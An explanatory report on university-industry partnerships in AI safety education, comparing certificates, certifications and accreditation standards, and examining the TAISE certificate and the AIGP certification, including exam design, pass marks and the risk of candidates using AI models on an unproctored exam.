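# University-industry partnerships in AI safety education: models, incentives and quality control

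## How the partnerships work and what a credential can tell an employer

AI safety education prepares people to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Universities teach it within degrees and in short courses. Industry bodies (membership, standards and professional associations) sell courses and examinations in it. Companies that develop AI models supply lecturers and research mentors. These organizations now do much of this teaching together, and it often leads to a credential, meaning any document or digital badge that attests to what a person has learned or can do.

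An employer reading a job application sees the credential but rarely the course behind it. The employer has to judge from the credential whether the applicant can do the work, and whether the issuer had any reason to pass people who cannot.

The words "AI safety" on a certificate also leave open what the holder studied. Some teachers use them to mean alignment research, the attempt to make AI systems reliably pursue the aims people give them. *Math for AI safety* (2026), which invites mathematicians into the field, points newcomers to ARENA, a curriculum on the engineering side, and to the Iliad Intensive, a month of full-time theory. In other courses they mean mainly security, which covers protecting AI systems from attackers and protecting organisations from attacks that use AI. ISC2, an association for cybersecurity professionals, lists AI security among the skills that employers were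 hiring for in 2026. Governance and compliance are a third subject. *AI Governance in Higher Education* (2025), which does not use the safety label, describes a university course where students work through realistic cases, document compliance and defend their choices under uncertainty. Someone can be good at one of these subjects and know almost nothing of the others, so a month of alignment theory is little evidence that an applicant can keep a bank's AI records in order for a regulator.

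### Five arrangements

Universities, industry bodies and companies combine in five main ways.

- A university and an industry body jointly issue a certificate, as Northeastern University and the Cloud Security Alliance do with the Trusted AI Safety Expert certificate (TAISE).
- An industry body runs a professional certification, setting a standard of competence and examining practitioners against it.
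- A university offers a course that a company employee teaches, as Harvard did with a researcher from OpenAI.
- A university runs a doctoral centre with industry partners, as the University of York does in safe AI.
- A fellowship programme pairs newcomers with research mentors, some of whom work at AI companies; *Math for AI safety* names MATS and SPAR as programmes that make such pairings for a first research project.

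Learners leave each kind of programme with something different. Certifications and jointly issued certificates are meant to be shown to employers. A university course leads to a grade on a transcript, and a doctoral centre leads to a degree. A fellowship may provide no formal document, in which case the evidence is a piece of research and whatever the mentor is willing to write in a reference.

### What each side brings and gains

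Universities bring professional teachers, a name that employers recognise, and the legal power to award degrees, which an AI company cannot buy. Companies and industry bodies bring practitioners who work with current systems. A company may also offer access to its models, computing power, funding, and jobs after the course.

There is some evidence that practitioners know things academics do not, but it is thin and concerns AI education in general. For *AI Education in a Mirror*, Akgun and Hosseini (2025) interviewed eight people from industry and six tenured academics, all with at least ten years' experience, about the hardest problems of their careers. Both groups had struggled with data and with adapting models. The industry group talked more about deployment constraints, limited resources and dependence on outside parties, while the academics talked more about adapting theory and about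 standardisation. Akgun and Hosseini did not ask what students should learn, but inferred how to improve the curriculum from the problems people described. They also give an example of how quickly a syllabus dates. Large language models came into wide use in the 18 months between the first draft and the final version of CS2023, a revision of three computing societies' joint curriculum guidelines.

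In return, a university gains fees, research funding and a claim to be teaching what employers want. An industry body gains fees, new members and some standing as the source of a young field's standards. A company gains recruits whom its own staff have watched at work, which gives it better information than an interview. It also gains reputation from its association with the university. It may also gain influence over what students learn, even without intending to, because a lecturer from a company will tend to teach the methods that company uses and the risks it worries about.

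These gains create conflicts of interest, in which a teacher, funder or examiner benefits from a result that may differ from what learners or employers need. Such conflicts are hard to design out of a partnership because they often come from the same ties that make a partner useful. For example, the lecturer who knows the newest models best may work for a company that wants to hire from the class.

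### Certificates and certifications

Standards bodies distinguish certificates from certification, though employers often treat the two words as the same. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Certificate Programs* (E2659, 2024) separates certificates of attendance or participation from certificates for programmes that test what they taught, and both of these from certification. The Institute for Credentialing Excellence (I.C.E.), an American body that accredits issuers, draws the same distinctions, and its *Certificate vs Certification* refers readers to a guide that lists 12 differences. The main differences are these.

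| | Certificate of completion | Assessment-based certificate | Certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the holder did | Finished a course | Finished a course and passed a test on it | Met the entry conditions and passed an exam |
| What the test covers | No test needed | What the course taught | The tasks of a job or role |
| Who teaches | The issuer | The issuer | Usually someone else |
| Expiry | None | Usually none | Lapses unless the holder renews it |
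| Can the issuer revoke it for misconduct? | No | No | Yes |
| Standard for issuers | Neither of the two below | ASTM E2659 | ISO/IEC 17024 |

Certificate programmes and certifications (the middle and right-hand columns) both involve a test, but the questions come from different places. In a certificate programme, the issuer writes a course and then a test to match it. A well-matched test can show that holders learned the course even when the course is weak. For a certification, the issuer starts from the job. According to ANSI's *How Much Do You Know About Certifications?*, which summarises a brief by the credentialing organisation Workcred, issuers usually use surveys, interviews or focus groups with people in the occupation to establish which tasks the work involves and what knowledge each one takes. Testing specialists then build the exam from that list. Holders renew their certification,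 typically every three to five years.

ISC2 sells both certificates and certifications. By its account, the certificates have no entry requirements and take an estimated nine to 16 hours of self-paced study, with untimed assessments. The certifications, apart from one entry-level credential, require relevant work experience. Candidates for certification do not have to take an ISC2 course, but they must sit a timed exam in person, agree to a code of ethics, pay an annual fee and keep up their professional education.

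Even so, the label is a poor guide. The ISC2 article that explains the distinction at one point calls ISC2's own certificates "certification programs", and it uses "certificate of completion" for courses that learners have to pass. According to *Certificate vs. Certification*, a comparison of the two types, neither is inherently more rigorous. A demanding assessment-based certificate in alignment engineering could tell a laboratory more than an easy certification in AI governance would. It is more useful for an employer to ask what the test covered and who set it.

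### What accreditation examines

Accreditation is an outside body's formal finding that an issuer follows a stated standard. It concerns the issuer, and nobody accredits the individual holder.

The standard for certificate programmes is E2659. An assessor checks both the organisation and each programme for which it issues certificates. The central requirement is a link between teaching and testing. The issuer must state what learners should be able to do, design the course to teach it, and award the certificate only to those who complete every requirement, including the assessment. The previous edition limited the term "certificate program" to training that does not grant a degree, which excludes doctorates (ASTM, 2018). The 2024 edition revised the clauses on financial management, scoring, programme evaluation, and outsourcing and commercial support, among others. According to ANSI, accredited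 issuers have had to use that edition in their annual reviews since January 2026. The clause on commercial support is the most relevant to partnerships in which a company pays for part of the course.

The international standard ISO/IEC 17024 covers the certification of people and goes further into the issuer's independence. ANSI's *Conformity assessment* (2012), the American adoption of the second edition, sets out what an assessor looks for. The certification body must base its exam on an analysis of the job and keep that analysis current. It must give all parties concerned a fair voice in designing the scheme, with no single interest predominating, so an AI company could sit on the committee but not run it. It must confirm each candidate's identity, have an invigilator or examiner present, keep out unauthorised aids and check the results for signs of cheating. Whoever decides that a candidate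 has passed must not have trained or examined that candidate. If an employer asks whether a person holds a valid certification, the body must normally answer.

The same edition allows one legal entity to offer both training and certification, but treats the combination as a threat to impartiality. The certification body must document the threat and show how it controls it, keep its certification work independent of the teaching, and avoid implying that buying its course would help with the exam. It may not require its own course if an equivalent exists. A trainer must wait two years before examining a former student, unless the body can show that a shorter gap does no harm. ISC2, for example, sells courses for its own certification exams and describes the availability of outside training as a cornerstone of its accreditation.

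A draft of the next edition, ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2025), widened the clause to cover training by a "related body". This includes organisations linked by contract, shared staff or common names, if the link gives one of them a stake in who passes or influence over it. Under that wording, a university and an industry body could not avoid the conflict simply by having one teach and the other examine. But the draft also dropped the two-year gap, letting a trainer examine a former student if the body could show how it controlled the conflict.

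The third edition of the standard, ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2026), came out in March 2026. It defines competence as the "ability to apply knowledge and skills to achieve intended results", and the scope of a certification as the jobs, roles or functions its holder can perform competently. It also adds requirements for certification bodies that use AI, and allows AI to monitor candidates during an exam. IAS (2026), an accreditor of certification bodies, describes a 36-month transition, so for now an accredited certification may still be based on the 2012 rules.

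Few issuers have gone through any of this. *Credentials are Like a Box of Chocolates* (Swift, 2018) reported that fewer than a tenth of the more than 4,000 bodies issuing personnel credentials in the United States had third-party accreditation. Roy Swift was then executive director of Workcred, an affiliate of the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), and had earlier built up ANSI's programme for accrediting credential issuers. ANSI therefore sells the remedy he recommends, and his count is now eight years old, but his complaints are specific enough to test. He wrote that too many exams are not based on a job analysis confirmed by a proper sample of the industry. Workcred wants more standards, and in ANSI's *Standards* Swift asks for them in certification, certificate programmes and workplace learning.

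Swift points out that an accredited university may issue a certificate that its accreditor has never reviewed. An employer who sees a well-known university's name on a short AI safety course may therefore assume that the course was reviewed, when only the institution was.

An accreditation assessor can establish that an exam is based on a job analysis and that the invigilators checked passports, but data on how people perform in their jobs is needed to tell whether holders do better work than they would have done without the credential.

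### Hidden quality and signals

George Akerlof analysed this problem in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), which considers markets where sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not. Suppose half of all used cars are worth $10,000 and half $4,000, and a buyer cannot tell them apart. The buyer will offer about $7,000. Owners of good cars will refuse to sell, leaving only the bad cars, and the price will fall to $4,000. The good cars go unsold even though buyers would pay $10,000 for a car they knew was good. Similarly, employers who cannot see ability offer a wage that suits the average applicant, and the best applicants look elsewhere. Akerlof listed guarantees, brand names, diplomas and licences among the institutions that counteract this problem.

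Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) shows when a diploma can work as a signal, an observable fact from which an employer infers an ability that can't be seen directly. The model has two groups of workers, one worth 1 to an employer and the other worth 2. Education doesn't make either group more productive. An amount *y* of schooling costs a less productive worker *y* and a more productive worker *y*/2. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least *y\** of schooling and 1 to everyone else, so reaching *y\** raises a worker's wage by 1. Less productive workers won't get that much schooling if it costs them more than 1, which means *y\** is above 1. More productive workers will get it if *y\**/2 is less than 1, which means *y\** is below 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups, and the employers' belief about schooling turns out to be right.

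Schooling signals ability only if less able people find it harder to get. If it took the same money and effort from more and less able people, either both groups would get it or neither would, and the employer would learn nothing. A short AI safety course charges everyone the same fee and takes everyone about the same number of hours. Where the fee does sort people, it sorts them by what they can afford. A certificate of completion is therefore a weak signal of ability, though it may show interest in the subject. A test can make the credential harder for less able people to earn.

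### Two exams compared

In this invented example, 1,000 people apply for AI safety jobs and all take an exam. Of these applicants, 300 are competent and 700 are not. Exam A passes 95% of the competent applicants and 70% of the rest, while Exam B passes 80% and 10%, respectively.

| | Exam A | Exam B |
|---|---|---|
| Competent people who pass | 285 | 240 |
| Others who pass | 490 | 70 |
| All holders | 775 | 310 |
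| Share of holders who are competent | 37% | 77% |

Without any exam, an employer picking at random would find a competent person 30% of the time. Exam A raises that to 37%, which is hardly worth the trouble. Exam B raises it to 77%, at the price of turning away 60 competent people where Exam A turns away 15. The general rule is Bayes' theorem. If *b* is the share of competent people among those who sit the exam, *s* the pass rate of the competent and *f* the pass rate of the rest, the share of holders who are competent is

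*bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

For a given pool of candidates, only the ratio of *s* to *f* matters. It is about 1.4 for Exam A and 8 for Exam B.

An employer cannot work out that ratio from the overall pass rate, which is the figure an issuer is most likely to publish. Exam A passes 77.5% of this pool. If 950 of the 1,000 candidates had been competent, the strict Exam B would have passed 76.5%, and more than 99% of its holders would have been competent. Because the two pass rates are so close, an employer needs to know who sat each exam, or how people of known ability score on it, to tell the exams apart.

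Retakes weaken both exams. If everyone who fails tries once more with the same chance of passing, the competent share of those who pass falls to 32% for Exam A and 68% for Exam B. With unlimited free attempts, both shares would fall towards the original 30%.

Spence's condition applies to the decision to sit the exam. Suppose each attempt costs $400 and employers, unable to tell the two exams apart, treat either credential as worth $2,000 to its holder. A person who is not competent has a 70% chance of passing Exam A, for an expected gain of $1,400 before the fee, and will take it. The same person has a 10% chance of passing Exam B, for an expected gain of only $200, and will not. A competent candidate would find either exam worth the fee. Exam B would therefore have almost no incompetent holders, provided people judge their own ability correctly. This protection weakens as the credential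 gains value, and above $4,000 even a 10% chance of passing justifies the fee.

### Why an issuer may prefer the easier exam

Candidates usually pay for these exams, and employers rely on them. As long as employers reward both credentials equally, every candidate, competent or not, has a better chance of passing Exam A, so an issuer competing for candidates has a reason to offer it. If holders also pay an annual fee of, say, $100, those fees bring in $77,500 a year for Exam A and $31,000 for Exam B. Akerlof's problem also applies to the exams themselves. Employers cannot see an exam's quality, so the better exam loses customers to the worse one.

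A provider that has also taught the candidates has a further reason to be lenient. The same conflict can arise in company certification, where one firm may advise a client on its management systems and then audit them. Singapore's national accreditor, the SAC, warns in *Considerations for Procurement of Consultancy Services and Conformity Assessment Services* that consultants who have trained and advised a company would find it difficult to refuse certification, even if the company fell short. Failing the client would reflect on their own work. A course provider that marks its own students is in a similar position, although the SAC's warning concerns organisations and gives no figures on how often the pressure changes a result.

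Other incentives favor a strict exam. Retake fees are one, since Exam B leaves 690 people who might pay again and Exam A only 225. Reputation could be a stronger one. Suppose a competent hire is worth $100,000 a year to an employer and any other hire $60,000. An average applicant is then worth $72,000, someone who passed Exam A about $74,700, and someone who passed Exam B about $91,000. Employers who knew this would pay far more for Exam B, competent candidates would choose it, and the lenient issuer would lose its best customers. But employers would first have to hire enough holders of each credential to notice how they perform. Few will have done so, because most credentials in the field are at most a few years old.

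## The Trusted AI Safety Expert certificate from the Cloud Security Alliance and Northeastern University

The Trusted AI Safety Expert certificate (TAISE) combines an online course with an exam, for people who build, manage or audit AI systems at work. Northeastern University, an American research university, and the Cloud Security Alliance issue it jointly. The Alliance is a not-for-profit industry body, founded in 2009, that sells training in cloud and AI security.

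In its earliest notice, *Trusted AI Safety Knowledge Program Overview* (2025), the Cloud Security Alliance announced on 24 April 2025 that "the certification" would launch that year. Two days later, in *Why We're Launching a Trusted AI Safety Knowledge Certification Program*, the Alliance's training director, Schorr (2025), offered learners a choice between an initial certificate of knowledge and a professional-level certification. The Alliance promised the same two options in its press release of 28 April (Cloud Security Alliance, 2025).

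Only the certificate is available so far, though the Alliance's appeal to donors still mentions a "future certification". *Introducing TAISE* (Theimer, 2025) announced it on 22 October 2025 as a "certificate program", but also calls it a "certification program". It is an assessment-based certificate by the definitions given earlier, because everyone must take the course, the exam covers what the course taught, and the result never expires.

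### What each partner supplied

The course came mainly from Northeastern. Two of its units took part: the Institute for Experiential AI, which works on responsible AI, and Experiential Digital Global Education (EDGE), which makes online courses for industry. The Cloud Security Alliance's *TAISE Contributors* credits seven developers, at least five of them from Northeastern. The university also provided learning designers, video producers and animators.

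The Alliance supplied its security frameworks, an existing market and a large pool of volunteers, who mostly reviewed the material. The volunteers work in security, risk and compliance at banks, consultancies and technology companies, and each received a digital badge for helping. One of them, Waller, quotes an Alliance project manager who said there were hundreds of volunteer contributors. So university staff wrote most of the course and practitioners commented on it, which is a sensible way to divide the work.

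Theimer's launch post advertises TAISE with a quote from one of the course's reviewers, Goutama Bachtiar, who called it "a movement disguised as a credential". The post describes him as "one industry leader" and gives his position on an advisory board at EC-Council, another training body, but omits that he had reviewed the course.

The Alliance sells the course on its own training site and runs the exam on its own platform. Neither partner appears to have published how they split the fee, who has final say over the content, or when the agreement comes up for renewal. These terms would affect how an employer judges the Northeastern name on the certificate. If the university takes a share of each sale, both partners gain when many people buy and pass the course. If it took a fixed payment for building the course, it has less to gain from lenient marking but perhaps also less reason to keep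 checking the course. The partners also haven't explained who wrote the exam questions or how they chose the pass mark.

### What the ten modules cover

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Trusted AI Safety Expert (TAISE) Certificate* lists ten modules, and each supplies six of the 60 exam questions. The table sorts the modules by main subject.

| Main subject | Modules | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
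| How AI works and what people use it for | 1. Introduction to AI; 2. Generative AI architecture and design; 3. Generative AI use cases and applications | 18 |
| Security, privacy and operations | 5. AI model lifecycle and threat taxonomy; 8. Cloud and AI security; 9. Data security and privacy; 10. Continuous learning and adaptation | 24 |
| Governance and compliance | 6. Model governance, risk management and compliance | 6 |
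| Ethics | 4. Ethics, transparency and explainability | 6 |
| Safety and security together | 7. Introduction to AI security and safety | 6 |

Half of the exam therefore concerns security, privacy, operations and compliance, and almost a third is background. Schorr defines AI safety as making systems behave "ethically, reliably, and in alignment with human values", and AI security as protecting them from attack and misuse. On that definition, only modules 4 and 7 are mainly about safety, and module 7 also covers security. *Trusted AI Safety Expert (TAISE) Certification*, a page by the training company Learning Tree for a three-day taught version, describes module 7 as covering the difference between safety and security, then the particular difficulties of securing generative AI. Module 3 adds some material on deepfakes, misinformation and bias.

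The course hardly covers alignment research. Its module titles and summaries include nothing on how to train a model to pursue the aims its developers intend, or how to test whether it is deceiving its evaluators. Waller tells prospective students that the course is not about coding or building models. A Meetup advertisement for an exam study session explains AI safety as "ethics, bias, hallucinations". The certificate might help a bank choose someone to review its AI suppliers, but it would be of little use to a laboratory hiring for an alignment team.

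The Alliance sometimes calls the certificate "Trusted AI Security Expert", which is a more accurate name. Its list of contributors has that heading, and its chief executive, Jim Reavis, used the name in two press statements in March 2026.

The course also teaches the Alliance's own AI Controls Matrix, a catalogue of measures organisations can take to develop and run AI systems securely. The Cloud Security Alliance's *TAISE Curriculum Overview* (2025) names it alongside ISO standards and the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency. According to the Meetup advertisement, candidates have to apply the matrix to realistic situations in the exam.

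The Alliance gains if more people know its frameworks. It runs STAR, a registry to which companies submit assessments of their own security, and Valid-AI-ted, a service that uses a language model to score those submissions. Valid-AI-ted bases its scores on the Cloud Controls Matrix, the older document from which the Alliance built its AI matrix (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). A security manager who learned the AI matrix on the course is more likely to adopt it at work. The harm is limited because the Alliance has mapped the AI matrix to the NIST and ISO documents, which the course also covers. But the Alliance has not published how many of the 60 questions depend on the AI matrix, which would matter to an employer that uses another framework.

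### What a pass requires

Candidates have 120 minutes to answer 60 multiple-choice questions and need 80% to pass. The exam is online, open-book and unproctored. The $795 price covers the course and two attempts, which candidates can use within two years. The Alliance does not sell the exam separately, so experienced practitioners who want only the credential must still pay for the training. It does sell two of its older exams without training, for $445 and $175.

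A candidate needs 48 correct answers to pass. With six questions per module, someone could get every question wrong in two modules and still pass by answering all the others correctly, unless each module has a minimum score. The Alliance does not advertise one. The two failed modules could be 4 and 7, which deal most directly with safety.

Guessing can let a candidate pass with even less knowledge. Suppose each question has four options, and a candidate knows seven modules perfectly but guesses throughout the other three. That candidate needs at least six correct guesses out of 18 to pass, and has a 28% chance of getting them, or 49% over two attempts.

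The second attempt is most helpful to candidates near the pass mark. If a candidate has a 40% chance of passing each time and the attempts are independent, the chance of passing at least once is 1 − 0.6², or 64%. The next table gives the chances for candidates of different ability, assuming that all questions are equally hard and that candidates learn nothing between attempts.

| Share of questions the candidate gets right on average | Chance of passing in one attempt | Chance of passing within two attempts |
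|---|---|---|
| 70% | 6% | 11% |
| 75% | 23% | 41% |
| 80% | 58% | 82% |
| 85% | 89% | 99% |
| 90% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

The pass mark does separate people who know 70% of the material from people who know 85%. The second attempt probably helps candidates more than these figures suggest. Under the general rules in the Cloud Security Alliance's *FAQ*, candidates may retake an exam immediately, and after each attempt they see how many questions they got right in each subject, so someone who fails can focus on their weak modules. According to Learning Tree, the questions come from a larger pool, which limits how much candidates can gain by remembering them. A third attempt could be expensive because it appears to require buying the whole bundle again.

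Employers can verify a certificate on the Alliance's exam site by entering the code printed on it and the holder's email address. They should also check which certificate it is, because the bundle includes two. Holders can use the certificate of completion for the training to claim professional education credits, but the Alliance awards the TAISE certificate itself only for passing the exam.

### AI models and the unproctored exam

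Nobody watches candidates take the exam, so an employer cannot be sure whether the candidate, someone else or an AI model answered the questions. Two minutes per question is enough time to paste each one into an AI model and copy out its answer. It is unclear from the advertised terms whether the open-book rule permits using an AI model, so this might not count as cheating.

AI models have been able to pass professional exams since at least 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 passed a simulated American bar exam, which includes a long multiple-choice paper. The models on sale in late 2026 are far more capable. The material in TAISE also suits them, because much of it comes from public frameworks that may be in a model's training data or that the model can look up. A model that answered 90% of the questions correctly would pass at the first attempt 99 times in 100.

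The Cloud Security Alliance does not appear to have published figures on how models perform on its questions. An employer could get a rough idea in a few minutes by trying a current model on the sample questions in the Alliance's *TAISE Prep Kit* (2025), which anyone can download.

The invented Exam B from the previous section shows how much this could matter. It passed 80% of the 300 competent candidates and 10% of the other 700. Suppose some candidates in both groups have a model take the exam for them, and the model always passes.

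| Share of candidates who use a model | Competent holders | Other holders | Share of holders who are competent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 240 | 70 | 77% |
| One in five | 252 | 196 | 56% |
| Half | 270 | 385 | 41% |
| All | 300 | 700 | 30% |

Even if only a fifth of candidates do this, the number of holders who are not competent nearly triples. Harder questions would not help if the model could answer those too. This practice also undermines Spence's condition, since the exam no longer takes a weak candidate more effort than a strong one. The certificate then shows only that someone paid the $795, and gives some evidence that the holder is interested in the subject.

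Nobody outside the Alliance can say how many TAISE candidates use a model, and many surely take the course to learn. But an employer who sees only the certificate cannot tell those candidates from the ones who used a model.

### "Expert" and "Foundational"

Although the certificate's title includes the word "Expert", the Cloud Security Alliance lists its level as "Foundational" on the digital badge page, *Trusted AI Safety Expert (TAISE) Certificate*. The same page credits holders with "advanced knowledge and applied skills", while Learning Tree calls the course "Intermediate". "Foundational" fits the entry rules best, since the Alliance requires no earlier qualification or work experience and recommends only a basic familiarity with AI, cloud computing and security.

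The badge also lists skills that the exam cannot test well, including AI threat modelling and "responsible AI strategy leadership". The only requirement for the badge is a score of at least 80% on the multiple-choice exam. A good multiple-choice question can test whether someone recognises a data-poisoning attack, in which an attacker corrupts a model's training data. But an examiner would have to read a threat model that the person had written for a real system to find out whether they can produce one. The course includes a library of prompts and exercises for practice, but badge holders need not have shown the results to anyone.

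### Donors

The Alliance also raised money from the public to finish the course. The October 2025 version of its *Back the Future of Trusted AI Leadership* reports $193,811 raised against a goal of $100,000. Donors might expect some influence over the credential.

Much of this may have been advance sales. A "Founder" gave $395 for the course and exam, about half the later price, and the Alliance donated a second place to a non-profit organisation. A "Benefactor" gave $5,000 for one place and 15 donated ones, which together would cost $12,720 at the full price. Benefactors also got publicity, an article of their own on the Alliance's blog and an early look at new modules.

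A later version, also titled *Back the Future of Trusted AI Leadership*, adds a $6,000 tier for companies. Each company receives five places for its staff and ten to give away, plus a feature on the Alliance's blog once one employee has earned the certificate. The blog feature gives the donor and the issuer a small shared interest in an employee passing.

The benefits advertised to donors don't include a say over the syllabus or the exam. The large donors also don't appear to be outsiders trying to buy that influence, since two of the five Benefactors named in the Cloud Security Alliance's *The Supporters Shaping Trusted AI* are the Alliance's own chief executive and one of its local chapters. The fundraising is a weaker reason for doubt than the money the Alliance earns from each candidate.

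### What the industry awards prove

In March 2026, TAISE won the SC Award for Best Professional Certification Program, which the Cloud Security Alliance displays prominently on the programme's page. The awards are run by SC Media, a cybersecurity publication, and its parent company, CyberRisk Alliance, which is unrelated to the Cloud Security Alliance despite the similar name. The 2026 awards covered 33 categories.

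Organisations must pay to enter the SC Awards, so the winner is the best only of the programmes whose owners applied. SC Media's *SC Awards 2026 About* lists the fee as $400 for early entries and $625 for others, less than the price of one TAISE bundle. The fee is too low to keep weak programmes out, so the award's value depends on the judging.

The judges include security professionals, SC Media staff and members of a network of chief information security officers, whose opinion of a course is useful because they hire people for security jobs. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) reports that the judges assessed each entry on evidence of effectiveness, including measurable outcomes, among other criteria. But TAISE had been on sale for only five months when SC Media announced the winners on 24 March, and few holders could have shown by then that they did their jobs better. The previous year's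 winner, according to SC Media's *SC Award Winners 2025 ISACA*, was a security management certification that had existed since 2002 and could have had two decades of evidence. Neither SC Media nor the Alliance appears to have published the outcomes the judges saw for TAISE.

The organiser also has a stake in the results. CyberRisk Alliance describes its business as an extension of cybersecurity companies' marketing teams. Its *2027 SC Awards* offers entrants "independent validation" of their work, along with press coverage, licensed logos and commemorative products. Because the organiser collects entry fees and sells logos to winners, it gains little from telling an applicant that its evidence is too thin for a prize. This doesn't mean that the judges were biased.

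A second award, a silver Globee in 2026 for AI certification and credentialing, adds little support for the programme's quality without published evidence or scores. Press coverage of the SC Award did not evaluate the programme either. eSecurity Planet's *Cloud Security Alliance Wins 2026 SC Award for AI Security Certification* (2026) describes the course contents and quotes an Alliance executive. It does say that learners gain a "foundational understanding", which is a more modest claim than the word "Expert" in the certificate's title.

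### Evidence the issuers could publish

Awards would matter less if the issuers published results. More than a year after the launch, neither partner appears to have released a pass rate, a count of holders, a study of whether the exam measures competence, or data on what holders did next. Neither advertises that the programme is accredited under ASTM E2659, the standard for certificate programmes. Theimer writes that the certificate "validates your ability to safeguard AI systems across their lifecycle" and strengthens a career, but gives no figures for either claim.

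A pass rate alone would show little, for the reasons given in the previous section. A more useful study would give the exam under supervision to two groups, one with several years of experience in AI security or governance and one with none, and publish both pass rates. The Alliance has hundreds of volunteers who could make up the first group, and it recruited testers for the course before the launch. It could then repeat the exam and let the inexperienced group use an AI model. If that group did as well as the experienced group had without a model, the Alliance would know that the exam needs a proctor.

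It has also not published an analysis of the jobs the certificate prepares people for. According to the fundraising appeal, the Alliance drew on its network of experts to identify what professionals need to know. That is a reasonable way to plan an introductory course, but a certification would need a more systematic study of the work.

### The case for the design

Most of these weaknesses come from choices that make the certificate easier to get, and some of those choices have good reasons. Candidates can study at their own pace and sit the exam at home, at any hour. A proctor would add to the cost and exclude some people who have no quiet room or suitable computer. The preparation kit is free, donors have paid for places at non-profit organisations, and the Alliance sometimes cuts its prices. A banner above one announcement (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) advertises half off online training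 and certificate exams for one day, on 30 November.

An open-book exam also partly resembles the work, since a compliance officer with a question about the NIST framework will look it up or, increasingly, ask an AI model. Memorising the framework would be a poor use of time. But the employer still needs someone who notices when the model's answer is wrong, and the exam gives no direct evidence of that ability.

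The course's breadth helps organisations where lawyers, auditors and engineers have to discuss AI risks with each other. Its ten modules can give them a shared vocabulary, even if none of them becomes an expert. The lack of a proctor hardly matters to an employer that buys the course for its own staff, because the employer wants them to learn and can see afterwards whether they use what they learned. Staff also have little reason to cheat if no promotion or bonus depends on the result.

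Hiring is different because applicants benefit from the certificate whether or not they learned anything. An employer could treat TAISE as a reason to ask about AI safety at interview, for example by having the applicant explain how they would assess a particular AI supplier. An employer that wanted stronger evidence before the interview would have to look to certifications such as the AIGP in AI governance or the AAISM in AI security management.

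## Professional certifications and the accreditation of those who issue them

The AI Governance Professional (AIGP) certification is for people who make sure that an organisation builds and uses AI responsibly and lawfully. The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), a not-for-profit membership body founded in 2000, issues it. The IAPP (2024) announced the exam in March 2024, when it was already selling a preparation course. AIGP candidates do not have to take that course, whereas TAISE candidates must buy theirs. A proctor supervises everyone who sits the AIGP exam.

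The IAPP's *AIGP Study Guide* (2026) divides the subject into four domains: the foundations of AI governance, the laws and standards that apply to AI, the governance of AI development, and the governance of AI deployment and use. According to the guide, certificate holders can deploy AI in a way that "ensures safety and trust", but mostly through policies, impact assessments and legal duties, so a holder may never have tested a model.

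### Who decides what the AIGP covers

The IAPP has given two accounts of how it decides what the AIGP exam should cover. In the AIGP handbook, the IAPP (2024) says it developed the list of topics, which it calls the body of knowledge, with an advisory board of researchers, governance specialists and people who think about regulation. In the handbook for all its certifications, the IAPP (2025) says that exam development boards use large-scale surveys of qualified professionals to draw up a list of topics.

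Both accounts could be true, because an issuer can start from experts' judgement and survey practitioners later. In 2023 there were few AI governance professionals to survey. But experts describing a job that barely exists are partly predicting what it will involve, and may include what they think it ought to involve. The general handbook also describes the members of the exam boards as privacy professionals, which might tilt an AI exam towards data protection. An employer can check for this by comparing the job description with the body of knowledge, which the IAPP publishes, promising not to test anything outside it.

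The IAPP changes about 10% to 15% of its exam content every year. If the changes are random, between 72% and 81% of an exam remains after two updates. This pace is probably fast enough for privacy law and general principles of risk management, but it may be too slow for questions about what AI systems can do.

### Questions, pass mark and supervision

The AIGP exam has 100 multiple-choice questions, about 30% of which belong to case studies. Candidates get two and three-quarter hours plus a break. Only 85 of the questions are scored. Exam writers commonly use unscored questions to try out new material.

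The sample questions in the study guide vary in difficulty. In one, candidates must identify the main purpose of an AI impact assessment. Many people with no training would pick the right answer, understanding the system's potential benefits and harms, over the return on investment or the computing power required. In another, candidates must pick from a list of five the three measures that a company should track once a model is in use, and a partly correct answer earns no credit. A candidate who guesses has a one in ten chance of getting that question right, compared with one in four on an ordinary four-option question.

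Candidates need a score of 300 on a scale from 100 to 500. The IAPP uses trial data, statistical analysis and the judgement of an expert board to set the number of correct answers that a competent person should reach, then assigns that number a score of 300. A score of 300 therefore does not mean answering 60% of the questions correctly. In the handbook's fictional example, passing takes 50 correct answers out of 75, or 67%, and 49 correct answers would score 292 and fail. Such a scale lets an issuer require more correct answers on an easier version of the exam, but outsiders cannot tell from the pass mark of 300 how demanding the exam is.

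Pearson VUE, a testing company, supervises the exam at its test centres or online. At a centre, candidates show two forms of identification and may not take devices or reading material into the room. At home, software compares the candidate's face with an identity document, the candidate photographs their surroundings, and a proctor watches and listens through the webcam and microphone but does not see the screen. This supervision makes it much harder to hand the questions to an AI model than in the unproctored TAISE exam, though a candidate at home might still hide a device from the camera. Employers concerned about this could ask where a certificate holder sat the exam.

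### Preparation courses and renewal

The IAPP sells classroom, live online and self-paced courses for the AIGP, along with a practice exam, and recommends at least 30 hours of study. It keeps course writers separate from exam writers and warns candidates that finishing a course does not mean they are ready for the exam. This separation partly addresses the concern about issuers who teach their own candidates, though the IAPP still earns money from both the courses and the exam.

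It also authorises outside firms as official training partners, and other companies promote their own courses. Their descriptions of the credential can be generous. Training Camp's *What is AIGP* calls it the only globally recognised credential dedicated to AI governance, without explaining what global recognition means.

Universities can prepare students for a certification exam by teaching its published topics in a degree or short course, without setting or marking the exam themselves. ANSI's *Questions Universities Can Ask Certification Bodies to Assess Quality of Certifications* suggests what to ask before building a certification into a degree, including whether the job analysis drew on a representative sample of the industry, what the pass rate is, and how a membership association keeps its certification work independent of its interest in recruiting members. Employers could usefully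 ask the same questions.

AIGP candidates must agree not to create or contribute to a competing certification for three years afterwards, which could discourage lecturers from taking the exam. A lecturer who took it to understand what students face could have trouble helping another body write a rival exam. The clause may protect the questions from copying, but it also makes it harder for competitors to recruit experts in a field that has few.

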